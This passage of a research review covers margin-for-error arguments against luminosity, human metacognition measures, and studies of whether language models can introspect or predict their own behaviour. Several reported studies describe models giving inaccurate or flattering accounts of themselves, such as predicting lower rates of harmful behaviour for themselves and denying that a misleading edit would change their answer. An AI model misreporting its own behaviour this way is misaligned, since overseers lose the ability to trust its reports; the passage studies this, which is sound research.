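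A creature could satisfy the requirement and still be luminous only if its confidence dropped suddenly at the exact point where the feeling stopped. Berker objects that no physical device passes that test. A warning light that turns red when a room gets too hot cannot change colour in an instant, yet people rightly rely on such lights. Srinivasan replies that her principle rules out very little knowledge. Even Henry often knows that his glass is at least half full, and he fails to know it only near the border. The barn example supports her, but it rests on the intuition that the woman does not know, so it would not persuade someone who thinks she does.

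### Confidence as the chance of relying on something

Goldstein and Waxman (2020) try to break the deadlock in *Losing confidence in luminosity*. They agree with Berker that the argument from all-or-nothing belief has no force against someone who ties feelings to beliefs, and they also reject the requirement about nearby confidence. But they argue that luminosity still fails once we say clearly what confidence is.

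On their account, a person's confidence in a proposition is the chance, across all nearby cases, that she will rely on it when deciding what to do. This differs from how probable she thinks the proposition is. Suppose a bag holds 99 red balls and one black one, and a $1 ticket pays $1,000 if the next ball is black. Billy thinks it 99% likely that the ball will be red, but he buys the ticket, as he should. He relies on the odds and never on the ball being red, so his confidence that it will be red is, in this sense, zero.

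An ideally reliable person would rely on "I feel cold" in exactly those nearby cases where it is true. Her confidence would then equal the share of nearby cases in which she feels cold. On the 100-point scale, if readings up to 5 away are near and all of them equally likely, that share is

confidence = (reading − 45)/10

for readings from 45 to 55. At the border, 50, it is one half. If knowledge takes confidence above 80%, even this ideal person knows that she feels cold only above 53. The band of ignorance is narrower than before, and the argument has used no safety premise, only the assumption that knowledge requires high confidence.

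This account relies on a definition that not everybody will accept. Someone could insist that an ideal person is fully confident whenever she feels cold, however close to the border she is. Goldstein and Waxman answer that she would then be relying on a falsehood in some of the nearby cases, so she would not be ideal. Their "confidence" also differs from the ratings people give in experiments, so evidence about those ratings bears on it only indirectly.

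### Whether reflection has a margin of its own

The last column of the table, on knowing that one knows, depends on the further assumption that the margin for feeling cold applies again to knowledge about one's own knowledge. Egré, building on earlier work with Jérôme Dokic, disputes this assumption.

Williamson gives the example of Mr Magoo, who looks at a distant tree and cannot judge its height to the inch. If Magoo knows that the tree is not a given number of inches tall, then it is not one inch taller than that either, because otherwise his belief would be too close to error to count as knowledge. Suppose that Magoo understands this about himself, draws all the right conclusions, and always knows what he knows. He knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall, so he can infer that it is not 1 inch tall, then not 2, and so on until he has ruled out every height, including the tree's actual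 one. Williamson concludes that people do not always know what they know.

Egré blames the word "know", which covers two kinds of knowledge in this argument. Magoo knows something about the tree by sight, which has a margin for error. He knows about the limits of his sight by reflection, which need not have the same margin. If we separate the two kinds, the chain stops after one step. Magoo can infer by reflection that the tree is not 1 inch tall, but he cannot use that conclusion in the next step as something he has seen.

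On the scale, this would let the woman know that she knows starting at 55 rather than 60. If she knows that she feels cold and that her margin is exactly 5, she can also work out that the reading is at least 55, which is more than she could learn from her sensations alone. Egré concedes that this inference is strong. It depends on her knowing the exact width of her margin, and Williamson considers it overwhelmingly plausible that people normally know this only roughly. The figure of 60 therefore comes from a model with one fixed margin for everything, and the true figure could be lower.

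Others give different defenses of the claim that people who know something know that they know it. Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, argues that a margin for error applies to what somebody learns from a single inexact look, not to everything they know. In *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection*, Dutant proposes a different margin requirement, which keeps safety but blocks the argument about Magoo. Das and Salow, in *Transparency and the KK Principle*, start from the idea that we find out whether we believe something by thinking about the thing itself, not about ourselves. None of these proposals affects the readings from 50 to 54, where she feels cold but doesn't know that she does.

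### Why high probability does not restore luminosity

A natural response is to settle for probability instead of knowledge. Perhaps the woman at 54 cannot *know* that she feels cold, but she can surely tell that she very likely does.

In Williamson's model, how probable something is for her depends on what she knows. At 54 she knows only that the reading is between 49 and 59. If those 11 readings are equally likely, the probability that she feels cold is 10/11, or 91%. The condition "it is at least 90% probable, on my evidence, that I feel cold" holds only from 54 upward, so it also has a border, and she is at it. Of the 11 readings that are possible for her, only the six from 54 to 59 satisfy the condition. So although she is 91% likely to feel cold on her evidence, there is only a 55% chance, on that same evidence, that the condition holds.

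So the probability of a state can be as hard to know as the state itself. Williamson (2008), in *Why epistemology cannot be operationalized*, generalises the argument to probabilities, partly to show that it does not depend on an oddity of the everyday notion of knowledge.

Someone can also know something when it is improbable, on their own evidence, that they know it. The most that a viewer of the unmarked clock can know is that the hand lies within a certain margin on either side of its actual position. The viewer knows that the hand is in this range only if it is exactly in the middle. With a margin of 5 positions, the range contains 11 possible positions, so the probability on the viewer's evidence that they know the hand is in it is 1 in 11. If we divide the dial more finely, so that the same margin covers 500 positions, the probability drops to 1 in 1,001, even though the viewer still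 knows that the hand is in the range.

Williamson prefers the clock example to an older one, the unconfident examinee. This student answers history questions correctly but believes he is guessing, because he has forgotten the lessons that taught him the answers. Some philosophers deny that he knows the answers. The clock example reaches the same result from the ordinary limits of eyesight.

### Single cases and long runs

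Signal detection theory and the margin argument both predict trouble near a border, but calibration and metacognitive sensitivity are properties of a set of answers, while safety is a property of one belief on one occasion.

When the perfectly calibrated ideal observer with a d′ of 2 gets a reading two standard deviations to the right of the midpoint, it reports 98% confidence that the grating tilts right. In 2% of trials with that reading, the grating tilts left and the observer still judges that it tilts right. If such a trial counts as a similar case, the observer does not know that the grating tilts right, even when it does.

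Lotteries have the same structure. Berker describes someone who decides out of pessimism that the ticket he has just bought will lose. He is very probably right, but he does not know it, because the balls could easily have bounced differently. Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, describes safety as modal rather than probabilistic. A single close possibility of error makes a belief unsafe, however rare such errors are.

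The usual experiments therefore cannot detect the failure. Suppose the woman answers "cold" at every reading from 50 to 54 and "not cold" at every reading below, and all her answers are correct. Her d′ would be as high as the test could measure, and if she reported full confidence, she would also be perfectly calibrated. If Williamson is right, she would still lack knowledge in that band despite these scores. For the same reason, the argument does not predict that people will be overconfident near a threshold, or that they will fail to use some of their evidence when judging how confident to be.

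Dokic (2014), in *Feelings of (un)Certainty and Margins for Error*, suggests that feeling sure or unsure is connected to the margin for error. In experiments by David Smith and colleagues, people and rhesus monkeys classified patterns on a screen as dense or sparse, and could press a third key to skip a trial. Both made fewer errors by using this key, and the people said they pressed it when they felt unsure. Dokic proposes that this feeling comes from a separate mechanism that monitors how well the visual system is performing rather than the pattern itself. A person feels certain when the pattern is dense enough that no small change would make it sparse. If the pattern is too near the boundary, that feeling is missing or turns into doubt.

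If that is right, confidence is a natural though fallible sign of whether a belief has a margin for error, and people should feel less sure near a border even when they happen to be right. Dokic only suggests this and leaves open how such a mechanism would work. He also does not claim that people feel certain whenever they know.

### Applying the argument to a language model

All of this work is about people and other animals. In Srinivasan's version of the argument, the conclusion depends on what a creature is disposed to believe, so nobody can apply it to a machine without checking that it holds there. The claims below about language models are therefore inferences, except where a source is named.

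The argument works only if the model's reports change gradually as the reported state changes. Berker and Srinivasan both note that physical systems rarely change by sudden jumps, and the internal workings of a language model seem to follow this pattern. The model computes a probability for each possible next word from quantities that vary almost continuously, so a slight change in its internal activity normally changes the probability of "yes" only slightly.

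The answer the user reads may still change abruptly. If the software always picks the most likely word, the answer flips from "yes" to "no" as the probability of "yes" drops from 51% to 49%. Stated confidence also moves in steps, because models tend to give a few round numbers. People sometimes rate the visibility of a stimulus in an all-or-none way too. But a jump makes a state luminous only if it occurs exactly where the state ends, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

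The Qwen model's confidence ratings differed between trials with real changes to its internal activity and sham trials. That comparison covers only two conditions, and direct evidence that reports vary by degrees would require testing changes of many strengths.

Srinivasan's assumption about dispositions is harder to apply, because it is unclear which situations are similar for a language model. The model very probably meets the assumption if "similar" means a small difference in internal activity. It might not if "similar" means a small difference in the wording of a question, because it might give different answers to two versions that a person would treat as the same. Srinivasan partly answers this problem by arguing that if a creature has no disposition at all to believe the same thing in two situations, that is a reason to count them as dissimilar. On that reading, a model would still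 have margins, but they could be wide for some changes and narrow for others, and nobody could predict them from the human case. Training might even make a model's reports switch so abruptly that the margin became negligible. The argument shows that there is a band of ignorance, but experiments are needed to measure its width.

Language models may not be able to know anything, because knowledge ordinarily requires belief and it is unsettled whether they have beliefs. This may not matter much here. Weatherson discusses Mark Sainsbury's version of safety, which requires the mechanism that produced a belief to produce true beliefs in all similar cases. If we apply this requirement to reports instead of beliefs, we can judge whether a model meets it without deciding whether the model believes anything.

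Researchers might, for example, inject a concept into a model at decreasing strengths, down to zero. "Something was injected" is true at every strength above zero and false at zero. If the model's chance of answering "yes" changes gradually with strength, it will be almost the same at the faintest injection as on a sham trial, where nothing is injected. A "yes" at the faintest injection would then be true but unsafe, since the model would have answered "yes" nearly as often without the injection. Better detection would not change this unless the chance of a "yes" jumped suddenly as the strength rose above zero. The argument sets no limit on how safe a "yes" can be at stronger injections.

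Weatherson's solution would require the report and the state to be the same thing. That is implausible when the model writes the report afterwards and could have written something different while in the same state. A model may do better when reporting on its answers. It can say whether it thinks a certain treaty ended a war by considering the war and the treaty, without inspecting itself, much as Das and Salow describe for people. It cannot use this method to find out whether somebody has altered its internal activity.

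Researchers can apply Goldstein and Waxman's definition of confidence to a model because they can restart it from the same point as often as they like. They could run an agent 100 times up to the moment it needs a certain file and count how often it goes ahead as though the file existed. The count estimates the agent's confidence in their sense, and it may differ from the percentage the agent states when asked.

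The argument also applies to the rules people give such agents. According to Williamson, one is always in a position to know whether one is complying with a rule only if the rule is trivial. "Ask the user whenever you are less than 80% sure" is not trivial. If an agent can tell how sure it is only to within 5 percentage points, it cannot know at 82% whether the rule requires it to ask. Its developers could instead tell it to go ahead only when it *knows* that it is at least 80% sure, which in the simple model means when it is at least 85% sure. The agent would then ask some unnecessary questions between 80% and 85%, but it would never wrongly go ahead. However, the new rule also has a threshold, and between 85% and 90% the agent would be allowed to go ahead without knowing that it was.

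## The view that a model's reports have a different source from a person's

The limit set by weak evidence and the margin for error apply to a self-report only if it depends on the state it describes. When someone reports 60% confidence in the tilt of a grating, they do so partly because the evidence is weak. Two positions deny that a language model's self-reports depend on its states in this way. The first is that a model's statements about itself imitate what people have written about themselves, so they can show human patterns without the human cause. The second is that the statements do not draw on the state they describe, so a pattern that presupposes such access cannot apply to them.

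### Statements learned from human writing

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word in text. In much of that text people describe themselves, saying for example that they were sure of one exam answer but guessed another, or that they could barely make out a face in the fog. A model that predicts such passages well has to learn what people tend to be unsure about. When a user asks the model how confident it is, it can produce the hedge a person would produce on the same subject, even if nothing inside it corresponds to doubt.

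This would explain why models describe in detail things that cannot have happened. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and wrote that it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan allow that some steps might loosely match real processing, since "thinking about" elephants could refer to internal activity that represents elephants' features, but they consider mimicry of human self-reports by far the most plausible explanation.

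The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general version of this view, in which all apparent metacognition in language models is a by-product of copying complex patterns from training data.

But a speaker can learn a phrase from others and still use it to report their own state. Children learn to say "I'm not sure" from adults, and they come to say it when they are unsure. The imitation position therefore depends on a further claim, that nothing in a model's training ties the words to its own states. This is plausible for a model that has only learned to predict text and please users, but less so when developers reward accurate statements of uncertainty. Liu and colleagues report that this method brings a model's stated uncertainty closer to its internal uncertainty.

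### A causal link from the state to the report

Comșa and Shanahan call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. The account of the elephant poem fails this test. Their example of a report that passes is about the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Whoever runs the model sets the temperature, so the model cannot have learned its current value in training.

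Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love and answered "high". The temperature affected the sentence, and the model reached its answer by reasoning about the sentence. The model sometimes answered incorrectly, and Comșa and Shanahan offered their examples as illustrations and did not measure its accuracy.

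Anyone who read those sentences could have made the same judgement. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a sleeping person whose temperature an experimenter takes. The person wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report, but nobody would call this introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues therefore require introspection to be more reliable than any process available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less. The criteria in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also rule out such inferences from a model's own output.

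Song, Lederman and colleagues asked four OpenAI and Google models to write a sentence and then judge their own temperature. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always judged it to be high when asked for a "crazy" sentence and low when asked for a "factual" one. Models that had written a sentence were no better at judging its temperature than other models that read it. However, neither group did better than chance, so the comparison was unlikely to reveal an advantage. Temperature is also an unpromising state to ask about, because the model has no direct access to it. It affects only the final step, which turns the model's scores into word probabilities.

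Requiring special access may also set a standard that people do not always meet. Comșa and Shanahan base their looser criterion on theories that people work out their own states much as they work out other people's, by interpreting behavior. Similarly, in Fleming and Daw's second-order model, a person rates their own answer much as they would judge someone else's, but still has a private sample of evidence. If such theories are right, people and models differ less in this respect than the no-access position suggests.

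### Comparing a model with its near twin

To test for special access, researchers need a state they can measure without asking the model about it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used the probabilities a model gives to sentences. For example, if a model gives "The keys are here" a higher probability than "The keys is here", the size of the difference shows how strongly it favours the first. The researchers can then ask the model which sentence is better English and check whether its answer matches those probabilities.

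A model's answers might match its own probabilities better than they match another model's simply because the two models differ. The fairest comparison is therefore with a very similar model, such as one given the same training from a different random starting point. If a model has special access, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match the similar model's.

Song, Mahowald and Hu tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used 1,048 sentence pairs and eight ways of asking, and based the main analysis on the 294 pairs that produced some disagreement among the models. All the models favored the grammatical sentence more often than chance, both in their answers and in their probabilities, so they had understood the question. Yet the correlation between the preferences in their answers and those in their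 probabilities never exceeded 0.25. It was no higher when a model's answers were compared with its own probabilities than when they were compared with those of its twin or another model in the same family. The correlation was significantly lower only for unrelated models, and the difference was just 0.03.

The second domain was word prediction, in which a model judges which of two words better continues a text. The researchers built 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. Neither word was correct in the nonsense and random strings, so a model's answers and probabilities could not agree just because both were right. Models again had no advantage in describing themselves beyond what similarity explained.

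These models' answers about language don't seem to reflect the probabilities that govern their writing. But this is a null result, and Song, Mahowald and Hu acknowledge that larger, closed models might behave differently. They also didn't train the models to describe themselves.

### Training models to predict themselves

An earlier experiment that did include such training had the opposite result. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models what they would do in hypothetical cases, such as what the second character of their response would be if they had to continue a list of animals. The researchers fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on thousands of facts about its own behaviour. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first and compared the two models' predictions of the first model's behaviour on new kinds of prompt.

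Meta's Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. More training examples did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

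Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from another company's model, without including any descriptions of the new behaviour. Its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised facts about itself.

They suggest that the models simulate themselves. In the animal example, the model would work out the word it would have written and then read off the second letter. This fits the failures they found. The models could not predict the main character's name in a story they would write, or the mood of a film review, and such long outputs would be difficult to simulate in one step. A model also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether it would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5%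 accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

Song, Mahowald and Hu object that Binder and colleagues did not compare each model with a closely related one. Llama may predict Llama's behavior better than GPT-4o does because the predictor and the target have learned the same associations, and a closely related model might do equally well. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes the middle position that models do predict themselves better than they predict others, because each has access to its own learned concepts, but that this does not show they are aware of their own processing.

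Simulation matters for thresholds even if it does not count as introspection. If a model rated its confidence by running through the answer again, the uncertainty in that answer would carry over to the rating. Its reports would get worse as the evidence got weaker, for much the same reason that an ideal observer's do.

### Self-prediction in stronger models

Most tests from 2026 favour the no-access position. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' predictions about their own behaviour with what they did in nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected. The models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

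| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Correlation with what it did |
|---|---|
| Its prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its prediction about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction about "capable AI agents in general", from the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the same questions | 0.35 |

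Showing a model the test questions improved its predictions, but asking it about itself did not. A model's answers fitted its own behaviour only slightly better than they fitted other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering, with models predicting rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The three strongest models were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a small advantage.

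Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models have learned a general theory of AI assistants, probably from text about them. In this version of the imitation position, the models' reports come from writing about AI rather than from people's accounts of themselves. But the researchers point out that a single run of a model can represent a property of one answer, though not a tendency across many situations. A model might therefore be able to report its confidence in the answer it has just given, even if it cannot report how often it gives in to users.

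Models can be badly wrong even when predicting a single answer of their own. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) added a short misleading statement to a school-level maths problem. GPT-5.5 changed its answer from 623 to 622 in nine trials out of ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. When the researchers showed them the edit and asked whether it would change their answer, both models answered no.

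Training improved smaller models' predictions of their own behaviour, but mostly gave them no advantage over other models making the same predictions. Zeng and colleagues found that a stronger model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, although one pair of models did show an advantage in self-prediction. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model trained on another model's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other model did.

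The best recent evidence against this view comes from models' explanations of their own judgements. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what each model would decide about a slightly different case. Reading the explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the predicting models' errors.

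Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. A model's own explanation removed 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more of the errors, depending on the model family. The advantage is small, but it appeared in all five families, and they attribute it to privileged self-knowledge. However, Song, Mahowald and Hu's objection applies here too, because every substitute came from a different family and an explanation from a near twin might have been equally useful.

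### Knowing whether an answer is right

A model's confidence in its answer is the self-report most like those in the human experiments. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained models to predict from an exam question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Llama 3 70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B, an unrelated model trained for the same task, reached 78.2%. This suggests that a model judges its chances by recognising which questions are hard, which another model can do equally well.

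In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) suspected that such comparisons hide private knowledge, because models tend to get the same questions right. Their three models agreed in whether they were right on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. If Llama and Qwen both fail on a question, signs of difficulty inside Qwen will also predict Llama's failure.

The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own internal activity or another model's as it read the question. Across all the questions, a model's own activity generally predicted its success no better than the other model's did. When the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activity had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but none on maths problems.

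Ashuach and colleagues describe these disputed questions as boundary regions, where models are less certain and success is harder to predict. So a model seems to have some private information about its factual knowledge near the edge of its competence, where general signs of difficulty help least. But the classifiers use the model's internal activity, not its statements, so the model may not use this information when it reports its confidence.

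### What each position predicts near a threshold

Suppose a model translates reliably from a language that few people can read but often miscounts the letters in long words, a task people find easy. It should be less sure of its counting than of its translations if its confidence depends on the evidence behind its answers, and more sure of its counting if it imitates people. On the imitation position, errors in its confidence would follow human ideas of difficulty or, in Blandfort and Pawar's version, common ideas about what is difficult for AI systems. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations using tasks that are equally hard for people and models.

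On the no-access position, a model's reports should be poor at every signal strength, not just near the threshold. Suppose researchers alter a model's internal activity in half the trials and ask whether it notices. An observer that has access, and gives false alarms on 10% of unaltered trials, would detect 22% of the alterations when d′ is 0.5, 53% when it is 1.35 and 96% when it is 3. A model without access would answer "yes" about 10% of the time in every case. Poor reports of weak alterations therefore resemble the human pattern only if the reports improve as the alterations get stronger. Even that improvement might not come from access, because a strong alteration may change what the model writes, and the model could detect the change by reading its own words.

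The prediction about confidence in answers has to allow for clues in the question. Suppose half the questions in a quiz are easy and the model gets 90% of them right, while the other half are hard and it gets 50% right. If it reports 90% confidence on every easy question and 50% on every hard one, it is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC2 of about 0.74. It can do this by telling easy questions from hard ones, without any access to its own processing. But its AUROC2 within each half is 0.5. A fair test therefore has to use questions that look equally difficult, or check whether another model that is given only the question can predict the first model's errors equally well.

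## Whether human self-monitoring gets worse near the threshold of perception

Even an ideal observer reaches an AUROC2 of only 0.71 at the 75% threshold. Human self-monitoring itself gets worse near the threshold only if people fall further below the ideal observer there than they do with clearer stimuli. To test this, researchers collect confidence ratings at several levels of difficulty and try to correct for the quality of the evidence, but the result depends heavily on how they do so.

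### Seventeen measures compared

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures of how well people's confidence tracks their accuracy. To check that the measures respond to bad monitoring, Rahnev corrupted some of the ratings, lowering confidence by a point on right answers and raising it by a point on wrong ones. Corrupting 2% of the trials in one dataset lowered the average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98, and corrupting 6% lowered it to 0.72. Scores on all 17 measures got worse.

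Rahnev then used three datasets to see how the scores change with difficulty. One came from the 20 people who judged tilted gratings at three levels of contrast. In the other two, 466 and 484 people judged online which of two squares contained more dots. Each completed only 210 trials, spread over many levels of difficulty, so he divided the trials into an easier and a harder half. He expressed the changes as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

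| Measure | Change from hardest to easiest trials (Cohen's d) | Better monitoring means |
|---|---|---|
| meta-d′ | +2.47 | a higher value |
| AUROC2 | +2.29 | a higher value |
| M-ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′) | −0.18 | a higher value |
| meta-d′ minus d′ | −0.58 | a higher value |
| Metacognitive noise | −0.29 | a lower value |
| Meta-uncertainty | +0.06 | a lower value |

Metacognitive noise is random variation that affects the confidence rating but not the answer. Meta-uncertainty is how unsure people are about the amount of noise in their own perception.

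The five scores that don't correct for performance, including meta-d′ and AUROC2, all rose steeply in every dataset as the task got easier. These scores are therefore lower near threshold, as they would be even for an ideal observer. The M-ratio, which does correct for performance, fell slightly as the task got easier, as though people used their evidence a little better on hard trials.

The evidence for that small fall is weak. According to the figures in Rahnev (2025), it was statistically significant in only one of the three datasets. An earlier version of the analysis, Rahnev (2024), included a fourth dataset and put the average at −0.08. The significant fall came from the dots experiment in which a computer kept adjusting the difficulty to each person's performance, so both halves of those data mixed many levels of difficulty. Such mixing inflates the M-ratio because people can give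 higher ratings to the obviously easy trials. If it inflated the M-ratio more in the harder half than in the easier half, the M-ratio would fall without any change in monitoring.

Subtracting d′ from meta-d′, which Fleming and Lau suggested as an alternative to the ratio, is a poor correction. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, explains why by considering someone who picks confidence ratings at random. That person's meta-d′ is zero at every level of difficulty, so the difference is −1 when d′ is 1 and −3 when d′ is 3. The score gets worse as the task gets easier, although the person's monitoring is equally useless throughout.

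### How two measures can point in opposite directions

Taken at face value, the table suggests slightly better monitoring on hard tasks by the M-ratio and slightly worse monitoring by metacognitive noise. But the two results may not conflict. Rahnev describes the measures as moving in the same direction, and he reports that all 17 scores fell when he spoiled the ratings. A raw noise level should have risen, so he may have reversed the sign of metacognitive noise. If he also did so when comparing difficulties, both measures would indicate better monitoring on hard tasks. The fall in metacognitive noise from hard to easy tasks was also significant only in the two datasets where the fall in the M-ratio was not.

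Such a conflict is still possible in principle, because the two measures compare people with different standards. The M-ratio compares them with an observer that adds no noise between answer and confidence rating. Metacognitive noise is the noise level at which a particular model of noisy ratings best fits their data.

Shekhar and Rahnev proposed this model in *The Nature of Metacognitive Inefficiency in Perceptual Decision Making*. People rate their confidence by comparing the evidence with a series of cut-offs, so that evidence beyond one cut-off earns a 2, evidence beyond the next earns a 3, and so on. In the model, these cut-offs shift at random from trial to trial, and the ones farther from the decision criterion shift more. Across six datasets, four measures of metacognitive ability were lower when people used stricter cut-offs for high confidence, which suggests that ratings become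 less reliable as the evidence gets stronger.

A second pattern in Shekhar and Rahnev's data fits the same model. They converted the hit rate and false-alarm rate at each cut-off to z-values and plotted one against the other. Standard signal detection theory predicts a straight line, but the line curved downwards, as expected if the outer cut-offs are the least steady.

Suppose someone's M-ratio is 0.90 on a hard task and 0.85 on an easy one. The easy task produces stronger evidence, which the person rates with the unsteady outer cut-offs, so the model predicts a somewhat lower M-ratio even if nothing about the person has changed. If it predicts 0.80, it can fit the observed 0.85 only with steadier cut-offs, which means less metacognitive noise. The M-ratio and the estimate of metacognitive noise therefore both fall as the task gets easier, although a lower M-ratio suggests worse monitoring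 and lower noise suggests better monitoring.

The kind of difficulty matters too. Guggenmos describes an experiment in which several days of practice reduced the noise in people's perception, and their metacognitive efficiency went down. This makes sense if the rating adds a fixed amount of noise. For example, if perception has a noise of 2 units and the rating adds 0.5, the total is about 2.06, because independent noise adds up in squares, and the rating keeps 97% of the original signal-to-noise ratio. If practice halves the perceptual noise to 1 unit, the total is about 1.12, and the rating keeps only 89%. Efficiency therefore falls even though the person's monitoring is no noisier than before.

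None of this suggests that self-monitoring is especially weak near the threshold. In Shekhar and Rahnev's model, it should even be most efficient there if people keep the same cut-offs, because faint stimuli rarely produce evidence strong enough to reach the unsteady outer cut-offs.

### Close to chance

The comparisons above provide little evidence about people who are nearly guessing. Rahnev excluded anyone who scored below 60%. He also advises experimenters to use tasks with a d′ above 1, or about 69% correct, because the M-ratio is unstable when d′ is small.

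Guggenmos simulated observers that calculated their probability of being right and then reported it with some random error. Their M-ratio fell slightly as performance rose above about 80% correct, and it dropped towards zero as performance approached chance.

Random error in confidence ratings does more harm near chance because the correct ratings are closer together. If d′ is 2, readings half a standard deviation and two standard deviations from the midpoint justify 73% and 98% confidence. If d′ is 0.2, the same readings justify 52% and 60%. A person whose ratings vary by ten points either way will usually still rate the stronger reading higher when d′ is 2, but will often get the order wrong when it is 0.2.

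The effect of noise near the threshold depends on where it enters. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* (2022) distinguishes noise that arises when people read out their evidence from noise that arises when they report their confidence. If readout is noisiest when the evidence is strong, metacognitive efficiency should be highest for faint stimuli. If confidence reports contain a fixed amount of noise, efficiency should drop sharply near chance. In both cases the monitoring process is the same at every level of difficulty, so even a clear drop in the M-ratio near chance would not prove that the process breaks down there.

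Guggenmos looked for the simulated pattern in data from 6,912 people in the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments. He calculated d′ from one half of each person's trials and the M-ratio from the other half, so that a lucky run could not distort both. The M-ratio again fell slightly as performance improved, with a regression coefficient of −0.08 for d′. Too few people performed near chance to show whether the M-ratio drops there.

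Even the slight fall depends on how the scores are analysed. It disappeared when Guggenmos took the logarithm of the M-ratio (0.01), and it more than doubled when he used a method that pulls extreme individual scores towards the group average (−0.19). He adds that ability and monitoring could really be related. People who are good at a task may also be better at judging themselves, or concentrating on the task may leave them less attention for judging their answers. A perfect correction for performance would hide such a relationship.

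His simulations also show that an experiment of ordinary size gives unreliable M-ratios when performance is close to chance. When observers were right 60% of the time and completed 250 trials, their M-ratios in two sessions correlated at only 0.2. It took about 1,000 trials to raise the correlation to 0.6. At 80% correct, 400 to 600 trials were enough for a correlation of about 0.8.

Unsteady cut-offs can lower the M-ratio even if no evidence is lost before the rating. Rahnev therefore warns against assuming that a low ratio means evidence was lost, which is how Fleming and Lau interpret it.

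### Whether monitoring has a fault of its own

Many researchers have taken the extra noise in confidence ratings as a sign that the brain has a separate system for monitoring itself. But a confidence rating requires people to judge how strong the evidence is, while answering "left" or "right" only requires them to decide which side has more of it.

Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, made the two judgements equally demanding. They showed 319 people two squares side by side, one with 100 dots and one with 85, and asked which contained more. In one condition, people also reported whether their chance of being right was above or below 75%. In the others, they saw a cue instead of rating their confidence. The cue indicated either that one side was three times as likely to be correct or that a correct answer on that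 side would earn three points instead of one.

When the cue favours the left, an ideal observer answers "right" only if the dots alone make "right" at least 75% likely. That is the same judgement as reporting high confidence in "right". Zheng and colleagues found about the same amount of noise in the cued answers as in the confidence ratings. If they are correct, ratings are noisy because it is hard to judge the strength of evidence, whether the judgement is about oneself or about the dots. However, every trial used the same numbers of dots, so the experiment does not show whether the noise grows near the threshold.

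Monitoring can still lose information that the decision had. In *Metacognitive evaluation of postdecisional perceptual representations* (Balsdon, Wyart and Mamassian, 2024), people judged either which way a computer-generated face was looking or which of its eyes was darker. After every two trials, they chose which of their two answers they thought was more likely to be correct. This avoids shifting cut-offs, because people compare two answers instead of rating each one on a scale.

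When Balsdon and colleagues delayed the signal to respond from 100 to 800 milliseconds after the face disappeared, confidence became less accurate for the darkness of the eyes and more accurate for the direction of gaze. A patch of visual noise shown after the face also made confidence less accurate for darkness, but not for gaze. They propose that this happens because confidence relies on a trace of the image that remains after the decision, and traces of simple features fade sooner.

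Here monitoring itself gets worse because of the passage of time and the kind of feature, but nothing in the results ties the decline to faintness. Faint images may also leave traces that fade sooner. If so, people would do worse near the threshold the longer they had to wait before rating their confidence. An experimenter could test this by varying contrast and delay together.

### Discriminating without noticing

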